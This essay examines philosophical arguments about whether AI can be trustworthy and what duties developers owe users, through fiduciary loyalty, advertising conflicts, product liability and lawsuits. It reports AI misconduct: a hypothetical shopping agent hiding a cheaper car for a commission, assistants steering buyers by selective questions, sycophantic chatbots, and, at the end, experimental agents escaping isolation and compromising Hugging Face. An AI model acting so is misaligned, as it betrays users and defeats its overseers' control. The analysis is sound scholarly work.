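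Metzinger also complained, on political grounds, that trustworthy AI was "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, separates this from his conceptual complaint, and either could be right without the other. The conceptual complaint accuses the expert group of a category mistake, describing something in terms that cannot apply to things of its kind, like asking what colour the number seven is. If Metzinger is right, a hiring tool that rejects good applicants works badly, but it isn't untrustworthy either.

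His next sentence, as Freiman quotes it, is about what an "untrustworthy corporation or government" could do with good, robust AI. But corporations are not humans. If they can be untrustworthy because people run them and can answer for them, then being human is not strictly required, and anyone who makes this objection has to explain what a company has that its software lacks.

### What the objectors think trust requires

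Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against five components of trust drawn from philosophers' accounts. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. She may also feel betrayed if the other fails her, and she expects the other to act from a certain kind of motive. AI can satisfy the first three components. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can be competent, and the passenger is vulnerable if it crashes.

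AI lacks the motive that some accounts of trust require. Accounts like Baier's require goodwill, but AI has no feelings towards anyone. What Ryan calls normative accounts require a commitment to doing what one ought to do, but AI cannot be held responsible for what it does. On the remaining "rational" account, people trust when they calculate that the other party will probably perform, whatever its motive. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan says it describes reliance and should not be called trust at all. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

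The argument's strength depends on which accounts of trust it covers. On Nguyen's account, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning it. This requires neither goodwill nor responsibility, so people can trust a climbing rope or a hiring tool. Ryan does discuss the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that people can have a kind of "quasi trust" in machines that seem to them like social partners. Ryan replies that such trust exists but is always misplaced. That follows if something must have a motive to deserve trust, which is the point in dispute.

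Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, has a better argument, because he starts from what trust is for. He draws on Jones and Simpson, who explain trust by the need it meets. On their account, people are vulnerable because they depend on one another for things they cannot do alone. Trust helps them overcome this, because the person they trust can respond to being trusted. When a recruiter tells a colleague "I'm leaving the shortlist to you", the colleague may well take more care over it, but saying the same to a program that ranks applications does not change the ranking.

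This also lets Al answer people who point out that we trust animals and institutions. He argues that animals and institutions may be able to respond to trust, whereas narrow AI (AI built for specific tasks) cannot. A guide dog learns that its owner is following it, and a bank may change its procedures when customers complain that it let them down. So Al can explain, as Metzinger did not, why a corporation can be trustworthy when its software cannot. He concludes that people should place their trust in those who can respond to it and be held responsible for it.

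### Obligations that come from a function

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp think the objectors have the wrong theory of trustworthiness. Accounts that require goodwill or good character were made for people, so naturally machines don't meet them. On Simion and Kelp's account, being trustworthy means being strongly disposed to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that things without minds can have a thin sort of obligation, which comes from their functions. For example, a heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning.

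An artefact can get a function from its design or from its history. Its design function is what its designer meant it to do. Its etiological function is something useful that earlier artefacts of the same type did, which helps explain why people still make them. Knives have the function of cutting because they have cut well in the past. The two functions usually agree, but Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis program that works exactly as designed, though its design makes it miss the most common tumours. If a machine's obligations came only from its design, as they would on one way of extending Hawley's commitment account to machines, this program would be as trustworthy as one that finds the tumours. Simion and Kelp avoid this result by letting the etiological function override the design function. Hospitals use such programs because they find tumours, so this one fails to meet its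 obligations.

On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. The requirements for trustworthy AI should therefore differ from one product to another. A credit-scoring program has to be explainable, because people need to know why they were refused a mortgage. A diagnostic program may not have to be explainable to patients, who might not understand a complicated diagnosis even with a thorough explanation.

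In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) defends Simion and Kelp against the objection that only beings with minds can have obligations. He says that many human obligations depend on psychology, but obligations that come from having a function do not. His own worry is about YouTube's recommender system, which exists because it keeps people watching and so earns advertising revenue. It does this very well, but researchers have found that it recommended a disproportionate amount of conspiracy content in the process. If fulfilling its function is enough to make the system trustworthy, it is about as trustworthy as a machine can be, which Carter calls a "non-starter".

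Simion and Kelp could reply that only representational functions count, meaning functions that involve getting something right about the world, like identifying a tumour or a face. Carter answers that this excludes too much. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for writing programs, is designed to produce useful code rather than accurate descriptions, so it would be classed with YouTube's recommender. He puts ChatGPT in the same class because its developers had optimised it for fluent conversation over accuracy. That was a fair description in early 2023 and is less so now that developers also train chatbots on problems with checkable answers, but his dilemma doesn't depend on it. Carter doesn't propose a fix, and he describes his points as quibbles with a promising account.

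Rune Nyrup raises the same problem with a second example. A lender wants to minimise defaults, and a scoring program may achieve this with high overall accuracy while regularly misjudging a small minority of applicants. The lender is satisfied, the program stays on the market, and by the functional account it is trustworthy. Nyrup also compares two recommender systems. The designers of one tried to reduce political polarisation and had only slight success, while the designers of the other cared only about engagement. The first system partly fails at one of its functions and the second fails at none, so by the functional account the second is more trustworthy, which is plainly wrong.

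Nyrup thinks the account works for knives because people who use knives want to cut things. But an AI system's function may be to exploit the people who use it, or to serve its buyer at someone else's expense. He proposes that a system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, taking into account how the system's arrival changes that practice. Doctors, for instance, are expected to explain a diagnosis so that the patient can decide on treatment. A diagnostic program that cannot explain itself may still be acceptable if the doctors around it understand the case. But if they rely on it so much that they lose this understanding, they can no longer explain the diagnosis to the patient, and the program acquires an obligation to do so.

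Nyrup's proposal gives the right answer about hiring. Recruiters who sift applications owe the applicants fair treatment, so a tool that takes over the sifting inherits some of that duty, even if companies buy it only to save time. The proposal also deals with Carter's dilemma, because the relevant difference between AlphaCode and a manipulative recommender is how each treats the people who depend on it, not whether either has the function of describing the world. The drawback is that nobody can determine a system's obligations just by studying its design and history. Someone has to judge what the practice ought to be, and Nyrup worries that many existing practices partly serve unjust ends. This drawback seems unavoidable, because whether a hiring tool deserves trust depends on what fair hiring is, and engineers cannot settle that by measuring the tool.

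### Two meanings of trust, or one

Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI has no motives or goodwill, but they argue that it can still be called trustworthy because trust in AI is a separate notion from trust in people. They ask what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for, rather than whether machines fit a theory of human trust. In the European guidelines, technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements, alongside others such as privacy, human oversight, fairness and accountability. Dermatology shows why the additional requirements are needed. Programs that detect skin cancer have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and it is often impossible to reconstruct how the programs reached a result. Calling such a program reliable based on its test scores would leave out much of what a patient needs to know.

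Zanotti and colleagues connect trust in people with trust in AI because both build on reliability and also require something ethical. This gives people some assurance when they are vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. The ethical element might be goodwill or a moral obligation in a person, and in AI it is features such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. The researchers do not extend this notion of trust to lifts and thermostats, which are less autonomous and less opaque than AI.

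Zanotti and colleagues argue that widening "reliable" to include fairness, instead of using "trustworthy" as a separate term, might turn ethics into a design specification and so take responsibility away from people. The same could happen with "trustworthy" if a company treats the seven requirements as a list of product features. Two of them, human oversight and accountability, describe what people around the software do, and a hospital could lose both by cutting staff without changing any code. So a separate notion of trustworthy AI is not nonsense, but part of what it measures is the conduct of the makers and users.

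Juri Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust is best to have. He compares accounts that require an agent with accounts such as Nguyen's that don't, and finds that each can distinguish trust from reliance, explain why trust is useful and account for feelings of betrayal. He thinks either concept would do if everyone knew which one they were using. The main danger is that people might confuse the two, calling a machine trustworthy in a thin sense and then, out of habit, expecting it to care about them or take the blame. Viehoff doubts this is common, and cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people willing to judge an AI's trustworthiness were no more inclined to hold it fully morally responsible.

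He also points out that the objectors overlook a problem with their view: if trusting a machine is a category mistake, so is distrusting one. A job applicant who says "I don't trust that software" would have to be told that she can only decline to rely on it, but she can't decline, because her prospective employer chose to use it. Viehoff thinks it matters that people can be angry and resentful about technology that large companies more or less force on them. Designers can also learn from this distrust that the public will hold a system to a higher standard than merely working.

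The objectors could say that she should distrust the employer and the vendor instead, since they can respond. That is good advice when she knows who they are, but often she doesn't, and her distrust has to start with the software that rejected her. It would be unreasonable to tell her at that point that she is misusing the word "distrust". But distrust that stops at the software lets its owners avoid much of the blame, so Viehoff's argument is a better reason to permit such talk than to be satisfied with it.

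### Trusting the institution behind the software

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani proposed a model of trust for both humans and machines well before the European guidelines. They reject the idea that a good record is enough to justify trust. In *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust…*, Buechner (2025) imagines that Jack has done a task every time Jill asked, which would give him a perfect score on Taddeo's ratio. Buechner argues that if this is all Jill knows, she should not trust Jack to do it again, because he may have done it only when he felt like it.

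What Jill needs is a normative expectation, which is an expectation she believes she is right to have. In the Buechner–Tavani model, A trusts B to do something under these conditions:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do it.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly.
4. A's expectation could turn out to be mistaken.
5. Once the first four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

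The responsibility in the second condition need not be moral or legal, since someone can fail at a task without wronging anybody. Ryan's objection still applies here, because he denies that AI can be responsible for anything. Buechner and Tavani answer with the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "diffuse default trust". Much of the time, people trust an institution to work properly without having any particular employee in mind. A program can share in that trust by standing in for a human member of the institution. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani (2015) uses this model to argue that people and artificial agents can have trust relationships at four levels, depending on how autonomous the agent is, how much the person risks and whether they deal with each other directly.

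Buechner has since criticized his own model. He added a requirement that an agent must trust itself before it can trust others, and he now argues that no artificial agent can meet it. Software can store the information that an agent, which he calls D, has been entrusted with a task. But without a self it cannot understand the word "me", so it cannot know that it is D. Giving it the equation "me = D" would not help, because it wouldn't understand the equation either. Buechner concludes that artificial agents, including ChatGPT, cannot know that anyone trusts them. They can still take part in trust as surrogates within an institution, but where they are not suitable surrogates, it is rational not to trust them.

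The surrogate idea is a weak defence of trust in machines, because a customer who trusts a bank's chatbot as a stand-in for the bank's staff is trusting the bank, much as Al would advise. But the idea does show why it matters in practice whether an institution stands by what its stand-in tells people. If the bank refuses to honour the chatbot's promises, the customer's trust was misplaced.

### Agents that respond to reproach

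Al limited his claim to narrow AI, and Ryan set general AI aside in 2020 as speculative. The chatbots and agents of 2026 are not narrow in this sense. The same system can draft a contract and then plan and carry out a long programming job. It can also react to what people say about depending on it. If a user mentions that she will send a translation to a court without checking it, the system may recheck the legal terms or advise her to hire a professional. If she complains that it invented a reference, it apologises and looks for a real one. According to Freiman, the philosopher Margit Sutrop allowed in 2019 that people might speak of trusting AI directly if it were human-like.

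This behaviour weakens Al's argument more than it weakens the others. Ryan can say that an apology without feeling or responsibility changes nothing. Buechner argues that programmers cannot even simulate an understanding of the word "me", because they would first need a detailed account of the self, and nobody has one yet. But Al's argument is about what trust accomplishes. If an agent takes more care when someone tells it that they depend on it, then trust has had some of the effect that he says it has between people, whatever is going on inside the agent. He cannot easily adopt Buechner's higher standard either, because he accepts that animals might respond to trust, and a dog does not need to understand the word "me" to do so.

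An AI can respond to a user without responding to her trust. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew responded readily to signs of approval, whereas a friend trusted for advice sometimes has to disappoint. Testers could look for this difference by reproaching an agent both when it has made a mistake and when it hasn't. An agent that apologises every time is only giving way to displeasure, while one that admits real errors and otherwise politely disagrees is acting more like a trustworthy adviser.

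A machine's response also may not last. A colleague who says "it won't happen again" can be held to that promise next month. A chatbot may begin its next conversation with no record of the promise, and by next month its developer may have replaced it with another model. Stored notes can preserve the promise, but the developer decides whether to keep them and whether the new model will act on them.

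The second half of Al's conclusion, that trust should go to those who can be held responsible, is therefore better supported than the first. An agent can apologise to the woman whose translation was wrong, but it cannot refund her, pay damages or lose a licence. If it promises her any of these things, someone else has to keep the promise.

### What a duty to build trustworthy systems would mean

If only makers can be trusted, then a duty to build trustworthy systems is really a duty to be a trustworthy builder, which covers more than building a good system. A company could sell an accurate hiring tool but secretly pass on applicants' data, or raise the error rate a year later to save on computing costs. The tool might pass every test on the day of sale, but customers would be wrong to trust the company. Metzinger's remark about robust AI in the hands of an untrustworthy corporation is a warning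 about this kind of company, which good engineering makes more dangerous.

The change of wording does not excuse poor products either. On Hawley's account, trustworthy people avoid commitments they lack the competence to meet. A firm that sells a diagnostic program it has barely tested has made such a commitment, and its good intentions do not help the patients. A trustworthy builder therefore makes things that work, is honest about where they don't, and stays to fix them.

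Even on Simion and Kelp's account, the most favourable to machines, people must answer for failures. A heart that stops has failed in its function, but nobody blames it. Similarly, when a diagnostic program breaches an obligation that comes from its function, a hospital can conclude that something is wrong with the program, but it can demand an explanation or compensation only from a person or an organisation. So whichever theory of trustworthiness is correct, the enforceable duties belong to the developers and to those who deploy the system.

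The objectors fear that calling the product trustworthy will obscure this. Freiman argues that when people trust the wrong object, they also assign responsibility to it, and the designers, operators and auditors escape scrutiny. He reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the excuse that AI is too complex or autonomous to trace who is accountable. She says institutions are complex and autonomous too, and they keep records of who did what. When a self-driving car crashes, the company that built it has to answer for it, and she sees no reason to treat other software differently.

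How often the label "trustworthy" misleads people is an empirical question, and Malle and Ullman's research suggests that ordinary users may be less confused than philosophers fear. The greater risk may come from firms that benefit from the confusion. An employer can tell a rejected applicant that "the system" made the decision, and a certificate calling the system trustworthy makes that sound like an adequate explanation. Freiman expects the label to survive philosophers' objections because governments have already written it into policy. It does little harm when it means that a system deserves to be depended on for a stated task, including by people who never chose it, and when the same document names who is responsible if the system fails. The applicant can't appeal to the system, but she can write to the employer, who can go to the vendor.

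## Do developers owe users trustworthy systems?

A duty to build trustworthy systems would go beyond the widely accepted duties not to sell dangerous products or lie about them. It might require a developer to test more than customers demand or to give up a source of income. How much it requires depends on why the duty exists. Writers have given four main reasons: developers invite people to rely on their products, engineers accept professional standards, users cannot check what they depend on, and an assistant that acts for someone owes that person loyalty.

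Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find and buy her a used car for no more than $12,000. She tells it about her commute, her children and her savings. The service is free to her because its developer earns a 3 per cent commission from partner dealers, and nothing from other sellers. The agent finds two cars that would suit her equally well, one sold by a partner dealer for $11,500 and the other by a private seller for $10,900. If it buys the dealer's car, the developer earns $345 and she pays $600 more than she needed to. She is unlikely to find out, because the agent shows her only the car it has chosen.

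### Invited reliance

If betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave wrong, as Baier thought, then a developer who encourages people to depend on a system ought to make it dependable. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer can make a commitment to users through a system's design, without a contract. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user's interests appears to be acting for her, and she reasonably relies on that. A developer whose agent promises to "find the right car and handle the purchase" therefore owes the buyer more than the operator of a website that lists cars for sale nearby does.

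A product's obvious purpose also creates expectations. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, says that people who trust an artefact feel entitled to its performance. They get angry at a car that won't start, but a gambler has no reason to be angry at a coin that lands tails. This entitlement comes from what the artefact is for, and usually from what its makers built, advertised and sold it to do. It can support a claim for compensation or a charge of bad design, but Nickel does not think it amounts to a right against the manufacturer.

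If the duty rests on a developer's invitation to trust its product, the developer can reduce that duty by promising less, even if people depend on the product just as much. An invitation to recruiters also doesn't explain what a developer owes the job applicants its software rejects.

### Professional standards

Engineers have responsibilities that don't depend on their employers' advertising. Nickel describes engineers as "standing behind" the things people use, and says they take on special duties to clients, users and society by presenting themselves as professionals. Nearly every engineering code of ethics requires them to avoid harming the public and to work from up-to-date knowledge.

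The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties and be forthright about conflicts of interest. They should also take extraordinary care with machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not deploy it.

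By these standards, engineers who know that some sellers wind back odometers should make the agent check a car's recorded mileage, even if the buyer never thought of it. But the standards are hard to enforce in software. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, whereas most programmers need no licence, and the ACM can do little more than expel a member. The executives who decided to take commissions from dealers may never have been members.

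### Dependence that users cannot check

Nickel begins his 2011 paper with the point that no one, not even a trained engineer, could learn enough to make a calculated choice about most of the technology they rely on. Lange makes a similar point about AI assistants. Users cannot see how a developer trained, tested or revised an assistant, and changing the settings or leaving does not protect them from decisions the developer makes for its own reasons. On this view, the developer's power over users creates a duty to make the assistant trustworthy, whether or not the developer invited them to rely on it.

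Nickel contrasts two views of what designers should do about users' trust. Under the "trustworthiness ethic", they should make a product reliable and then persuade people that it is, by whatever psychological means work. He defends the "justified trust ethic", which also requires designers to give users sound evidence that the product deserves trust and to avoid irrelevant evidence that could mislead them.

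Nickel considers two objections. One is that people reason badly about risk, so the evidence would not help them. He answers that some good evidence requires no arithmetic. For example, a user can understand that an authority will punish the designer if the product fails, or that independent people who share the user's values have staked their reputations on it.

The other objection, drawn from Plato's *Meno*, is that it shouldn't matter whether users of a good product have good reasons to trust it, since a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who can justify the belief. Nickel replies that trust without good reasons is brittle. Someone who trusts a social network's privacy only because her friends have had no trouble may abandon it after one friend's bad experience, even if that friend was at fault. He adds that respecting people means letting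 them decide based on relevant information.

The reply about brittleness is the weaker of the two, because habit can also keep trust stable. Evidence matters mainly because the buyer doesn't know whether her agent is trustworthy and can't tell from its soothing voice.

### Loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, exercises judgement on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online services as "information fiduciaries". According to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), these services would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, because people entrust them with personal information. Agency law imposes a similar duty on people who act for others. As Noam Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with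 their relationship.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on human-like design. A company that makes software behave like an adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. A platform that takes money from payday lenders would at least have to disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans. If the conflict of interest is serious enough, Erickson thinks the software could refuse to advise and explain why.

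Lange's version is stricter. He argues that developers owe the users of long-term assistants loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even when nobody is worse off. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because no one can rely on her judgement when she stands to gain. A developer must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it from affecting decisions. If both fail, the developer must stop the activity.

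Fiduciary proposals differ on how far an assistant should protect users from themselves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to the user in everything the law allows, and that it is disloyal if it puts its developer's idea of harmlessness above a benefit to the user. Erickson's fiduciary would refuse to help with self-harm but would give an adult information about vaping, with a warning.

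The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that the fiduciary model suits online platforms at all. As Lange summarises their objections, the platforms' conflicts of interest are structural, enforcement would be difficult on such a scale, and the reassuring label might displace stronger regulation. He responds by limiting his proposal to extended relationships with AI assistants and offering it as an addition to regulation. This addresses the objection about displacing regulation better than the one about conflicts of interest. Lange says that developers often train commercial assistants to increase engagement, the time and attention users give a product. That training can build the conflict of interest into the advice itself, whereas a financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice.

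Under his limit, a single purchase through the used-car agent may be too brief to count as the kind of relationship he describes, unless the agent is part of an assistant the buyer has used for months. Agency law offers a better reason for loyalty here, because she has entrusted the agent with a decision and up to $12,000.

### Applying the four grounds to the used-car agent

| Ground | How competent the agent must be | Telling the buyer about the commission | Taking the commission |
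|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reliance | As good as its design and advertising suggest | Necessary if the agent seems to be on her side | Acceptable if the developer never implied otherwise |
| Professional standards | As good as careful engineers would make it, including checks she didn't request | Necessary | Acceptable once she knows |
| Inability to check | Best where she could not spot a fault herself, such as hidden crash damage | Necessary, in a form she can use | Acceptable only if someone can check the agent's choices for bias |
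| Loyalty | Careful and well informed, though honest mistakes are no breach | Necessary but insufficient | Wrong unless the developer can keep it from affecting the agent |

A secret commission is wrong on all four grounds if the agent seems to work for the buyer. Whether a disclosed commission is wrong depends on which ground we apply. Suppose the agent tells the buyer, before she approves the purchase, that its developer earns 3 per cent from this dealer. That would probably satisfy a professional code, but she still wouldn't know about the private seller's car or whether the commission changed the agent's choice.

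The developer could eliminate the conflict by charging her a flat fee. Even a $100 fee would leave her $500 better off than buying the dealer's car. Collecting 3 per cent from every seller would nearly eliminate it, though the developer would still earn $18 more on the more expensive car. A fixed payment from every seller would remove that difference.

Hiding from the ranking software which sellers pay the developer may not be enough to neutralise the conflict of interest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a shopping assistant can still favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. If partner dealers mostly sell low-mileage cars, the assistant can ask the buyer how much mileage matters to her and never mention repair costs. She answers truthfully, the ranking follows her answer, and she may get a worse car. The study shows that an unbiased final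 ranking is poor evidence that an assistant serves the buyer's interests, but because it used synthetic tests, it does not show how often companies do this or how much shoppers lose.

Loyalty seems the right standard for an agent that spends someone's money, because the buyer has given up the chance to compare the cars herself. Disclosure is probably enough for a site that displays both cars and marks the dealer's as sponsored.

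### Advertising in chat assistants

Advertising has made the same conflict common in general-purpose assistants. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares what companies had officially documented about advertising in their assistants by May 2026. The assistants that carried advertising mostly used clearly labelled sponsored units. Google and Microsoft filled these in AI Overviews and Copilot with ads from existing campaigns, while Perplexity let people buy products directly. Other assistants had no documented advertising, or their companies had promised to keep them ad-free.

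A label shows users which part of the screen an advertiser paid for. Newspapers have long printed advertisements beside their articles, and readers accept this as long as advertisers don't write the articles. The harder question is whether advertising income affects an assistant's unlabelled answer, including which questions it asks and which products it leaves out. Unlike a newspaper, an assistant may also know about a user's debts or illnesses.

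Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding a request for a comparison, roughly twenty words long, removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. These results suggest that the models could compare products fairly when asked. But only users who already suspect bias would think to ask, and a developer could easily make the comparison standard.

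Lange would not be satisfied with labels. He distinguishes three kinds of measure. Developers may freely optimise signals that track whether users benefit. Measures of satisfaction are only a rough guide to benefit. Measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue set the company's interests against those of its users. This conflict remains when users pay for a subscription, because the company also profits when they fail to cancel. Erickson would let companies pursue engagement as long as they put users' interests first.

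Labelled advertising seems tolerable when someone asks for a lasagne recipe, provided the company can show that the advertising doesn't affect the answer. It is much harder to defend beside advice about debt, because the advertiser may be a lender and the person asking is often desperate.

### Whether warnings are enough

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Lange argues that such disclaimers cannot cancel a duty created by the product's design, and that fiduciary law usually treats contracts that disclaim an undertaking the same way. But the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed to had they bargained. If they are right, an informed user could agree to waive them. Even so, a sentence in terms of service that she never read is weak evidence that she agreed.

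Lewis, Marsh and Pitt (2021), in *AI vs “AI”*, object to companies that market AI as trustworthy and then, once they have sold it, say it is beyond their control. They mock a self-driving car maker that blames the driver for a crash because "you should have been paying attention". A driver who has to pay attention is doing the work they bought the car to avoid.

A warning is more useful when the user can act on it. If the agent displays a warning that it has no accident records for imported cars and suggests an inspection, the buyer can pay for one or choose another car. The developer has then done much of what it owes her on that point. With a general notice that the agent "may be inaccurate", she can only repeat the whole search. Warnings to the buyer do not protect other people, such as pedestrians, from a car with bad brakes.

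### How much reliability, and at what cost

Nobody can build a faultless agent, so the duty has to stop somewhere. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people ought to take a precaution when its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *PL*

Suppose 4 per cent of the cars the agent would choose have hidden crash damage, which costs the buyer $3,000 on average. Her expected loss is $120 per purchase. A $10 history report that detects three-quarters of these cars would reduce that loss to $30, so the developer should build the report into the service. A $150 mechanic's inspection could save her at most another $30, so the developer needn't provide one, though the agent might offer it.

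The answer changes if a fault can kill someone. If one uninspected car in 20,000 has a fault that will cause a death, and the developer values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss is $500 per car, so the $150 inspection is well worth its cost. The result depends on estimates that the developer is best placed to make but has reasons to understate.

Lange therefore wants outsiders to review a developer's claim that some precaution costs too much. They should have no commercial ties to the company, see its data and cost models, and be free to publish what they find. He also thinks developers have a duty to find out about harm. A company that could detect a harmful pattern across thousands of conversations but doesn't look is at fault even if it could not have prevented the harm. But looking also has a drawback for users, since the company has to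 observe them more closely.

### When many companies contribute

People largely blamed the Quebec Bridge collapse on one man, the consulting engineer Theodore Cooper. He had extended an established type of design without enough testing and was out of touch with the workers who saw the bridge failing. When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and a motorway bridge fell in Genoa, distrust spread to companies and government overseers. Nickel explains that governments, large firms and auditors have since taken over some of the responsibility engineers once carried, so trust in engineering has become more diffuse.

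The used-car agent might involve a company that trained the language model, another that built the shopping service, a marketplace and hundreds of dealers. Lange holds that each party's duties depend on what it controls, and parties who share control share the duties. The shopping company is responsible for the commission because it chose it, and the model's developer is responsible if it trained the model to flatter or mislead. He leaves open who is responsible when people download a model and run or modify it themselves.

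The rule is fair to the companies but inconvenient for the buyer, who can't see which of them controlled what. She would be better off if the company that offered the service had to compensate her first and then recovered the money from whoever was at fault.

### People who are not users

Loyalty to a user can harm other people. An agent could save a buyer money by falsely telling a private seller that a cheaper offer exists elsewhere. A loyal hiring tool would serve the employer, who may benefit from rejecting applicants as cheaply as possible. *AI Agents and the Law* makes an exception for unlawful acts, but many unfair acts are lawful. Professional codes handle this problem better because they protect the public as well as the client.

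Nickel gives an example of how easily designers overlook such people. A paper on electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates suggested that perhaps "the clearest indicator of voter trust" was the absence of recount requests and recorded fraud. The voters were several thousand citizens whom the rulers' courts had appointed, more than four-fifths of them men. The paper did not address what citizens without a vote thought of the system.

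Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that developers owe something to whole communities. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy of understanding people through their relationships with others, and want developers to work with communities throughout a system's life. They also think people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust a system, even one that complies with every official principle. Consultation would help developers discover harms they had not thought of, but they would still have to decide what to do when users and the wider community want different things, which often happens when one group pays for a system that judges another.

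### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, which is close to Nickel's idea of entitlement. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

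The directive settles some disputes about the limits of the duty, at least for dangerous products. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract. If several are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers. To help people who cannot inspect software, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

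The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the buyer would need to rely on contract or consumer law to recover her $600. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so lawyers will probably dispute whether harmful advice from a chatbot is defective software or just bad information.

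### Chatbots as products in the United States

American courts have begun to face the same question. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The company argued that it provided a service, which product liability law does not cover. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed.

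This ruling decided only whether Garcia had a case to argue. The court did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death. It refused the defendants' request to certify an immediate appeal (George Mason University, 2026). The parties then agreed to settle, so there was no trial, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported the case's dismissal in January 2026. Other courts may follow the ruling but don't have to.

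The next test is a group of twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, which a state judge coordinated on 3 February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and National Law Review noted that this could decide the matter if a court agreed. OpenAI has also denied that its products were responsible for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family is among the plaintiffs (Fortune, 2026). The families were still fighting their cases on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

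Some of the claims concern people who were not users. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

Plaintiffs may be able to win a negligence claim without proving that a chatbot is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, a verdict discussed in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Negligence requires proof that a company was careless, whereas strict product liability requires only a defect that caused the harm. Carelessness can be considerably harder to prove for families who cannot see how a company built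 or tested its chatbot.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

State governments have based their cases more on what OpenAI said about its products. Eight states sued the company on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that it made unfounded claims of safety, and that the states also dispute its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". These suits resemble the argument from invited reliance and are limited in the same way, because a company that had promised less would be harder to sue.

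California's suit of 16 November 2026 goes beyond misleading claims and accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to rights the whole community shares. The suit concerns a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face could have suffered the attack without using ChatGPT, so the nuisance claim rests on what a developer owes to people and companies that don't use its products.

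OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said that someone or something had gained access to five customer datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27.

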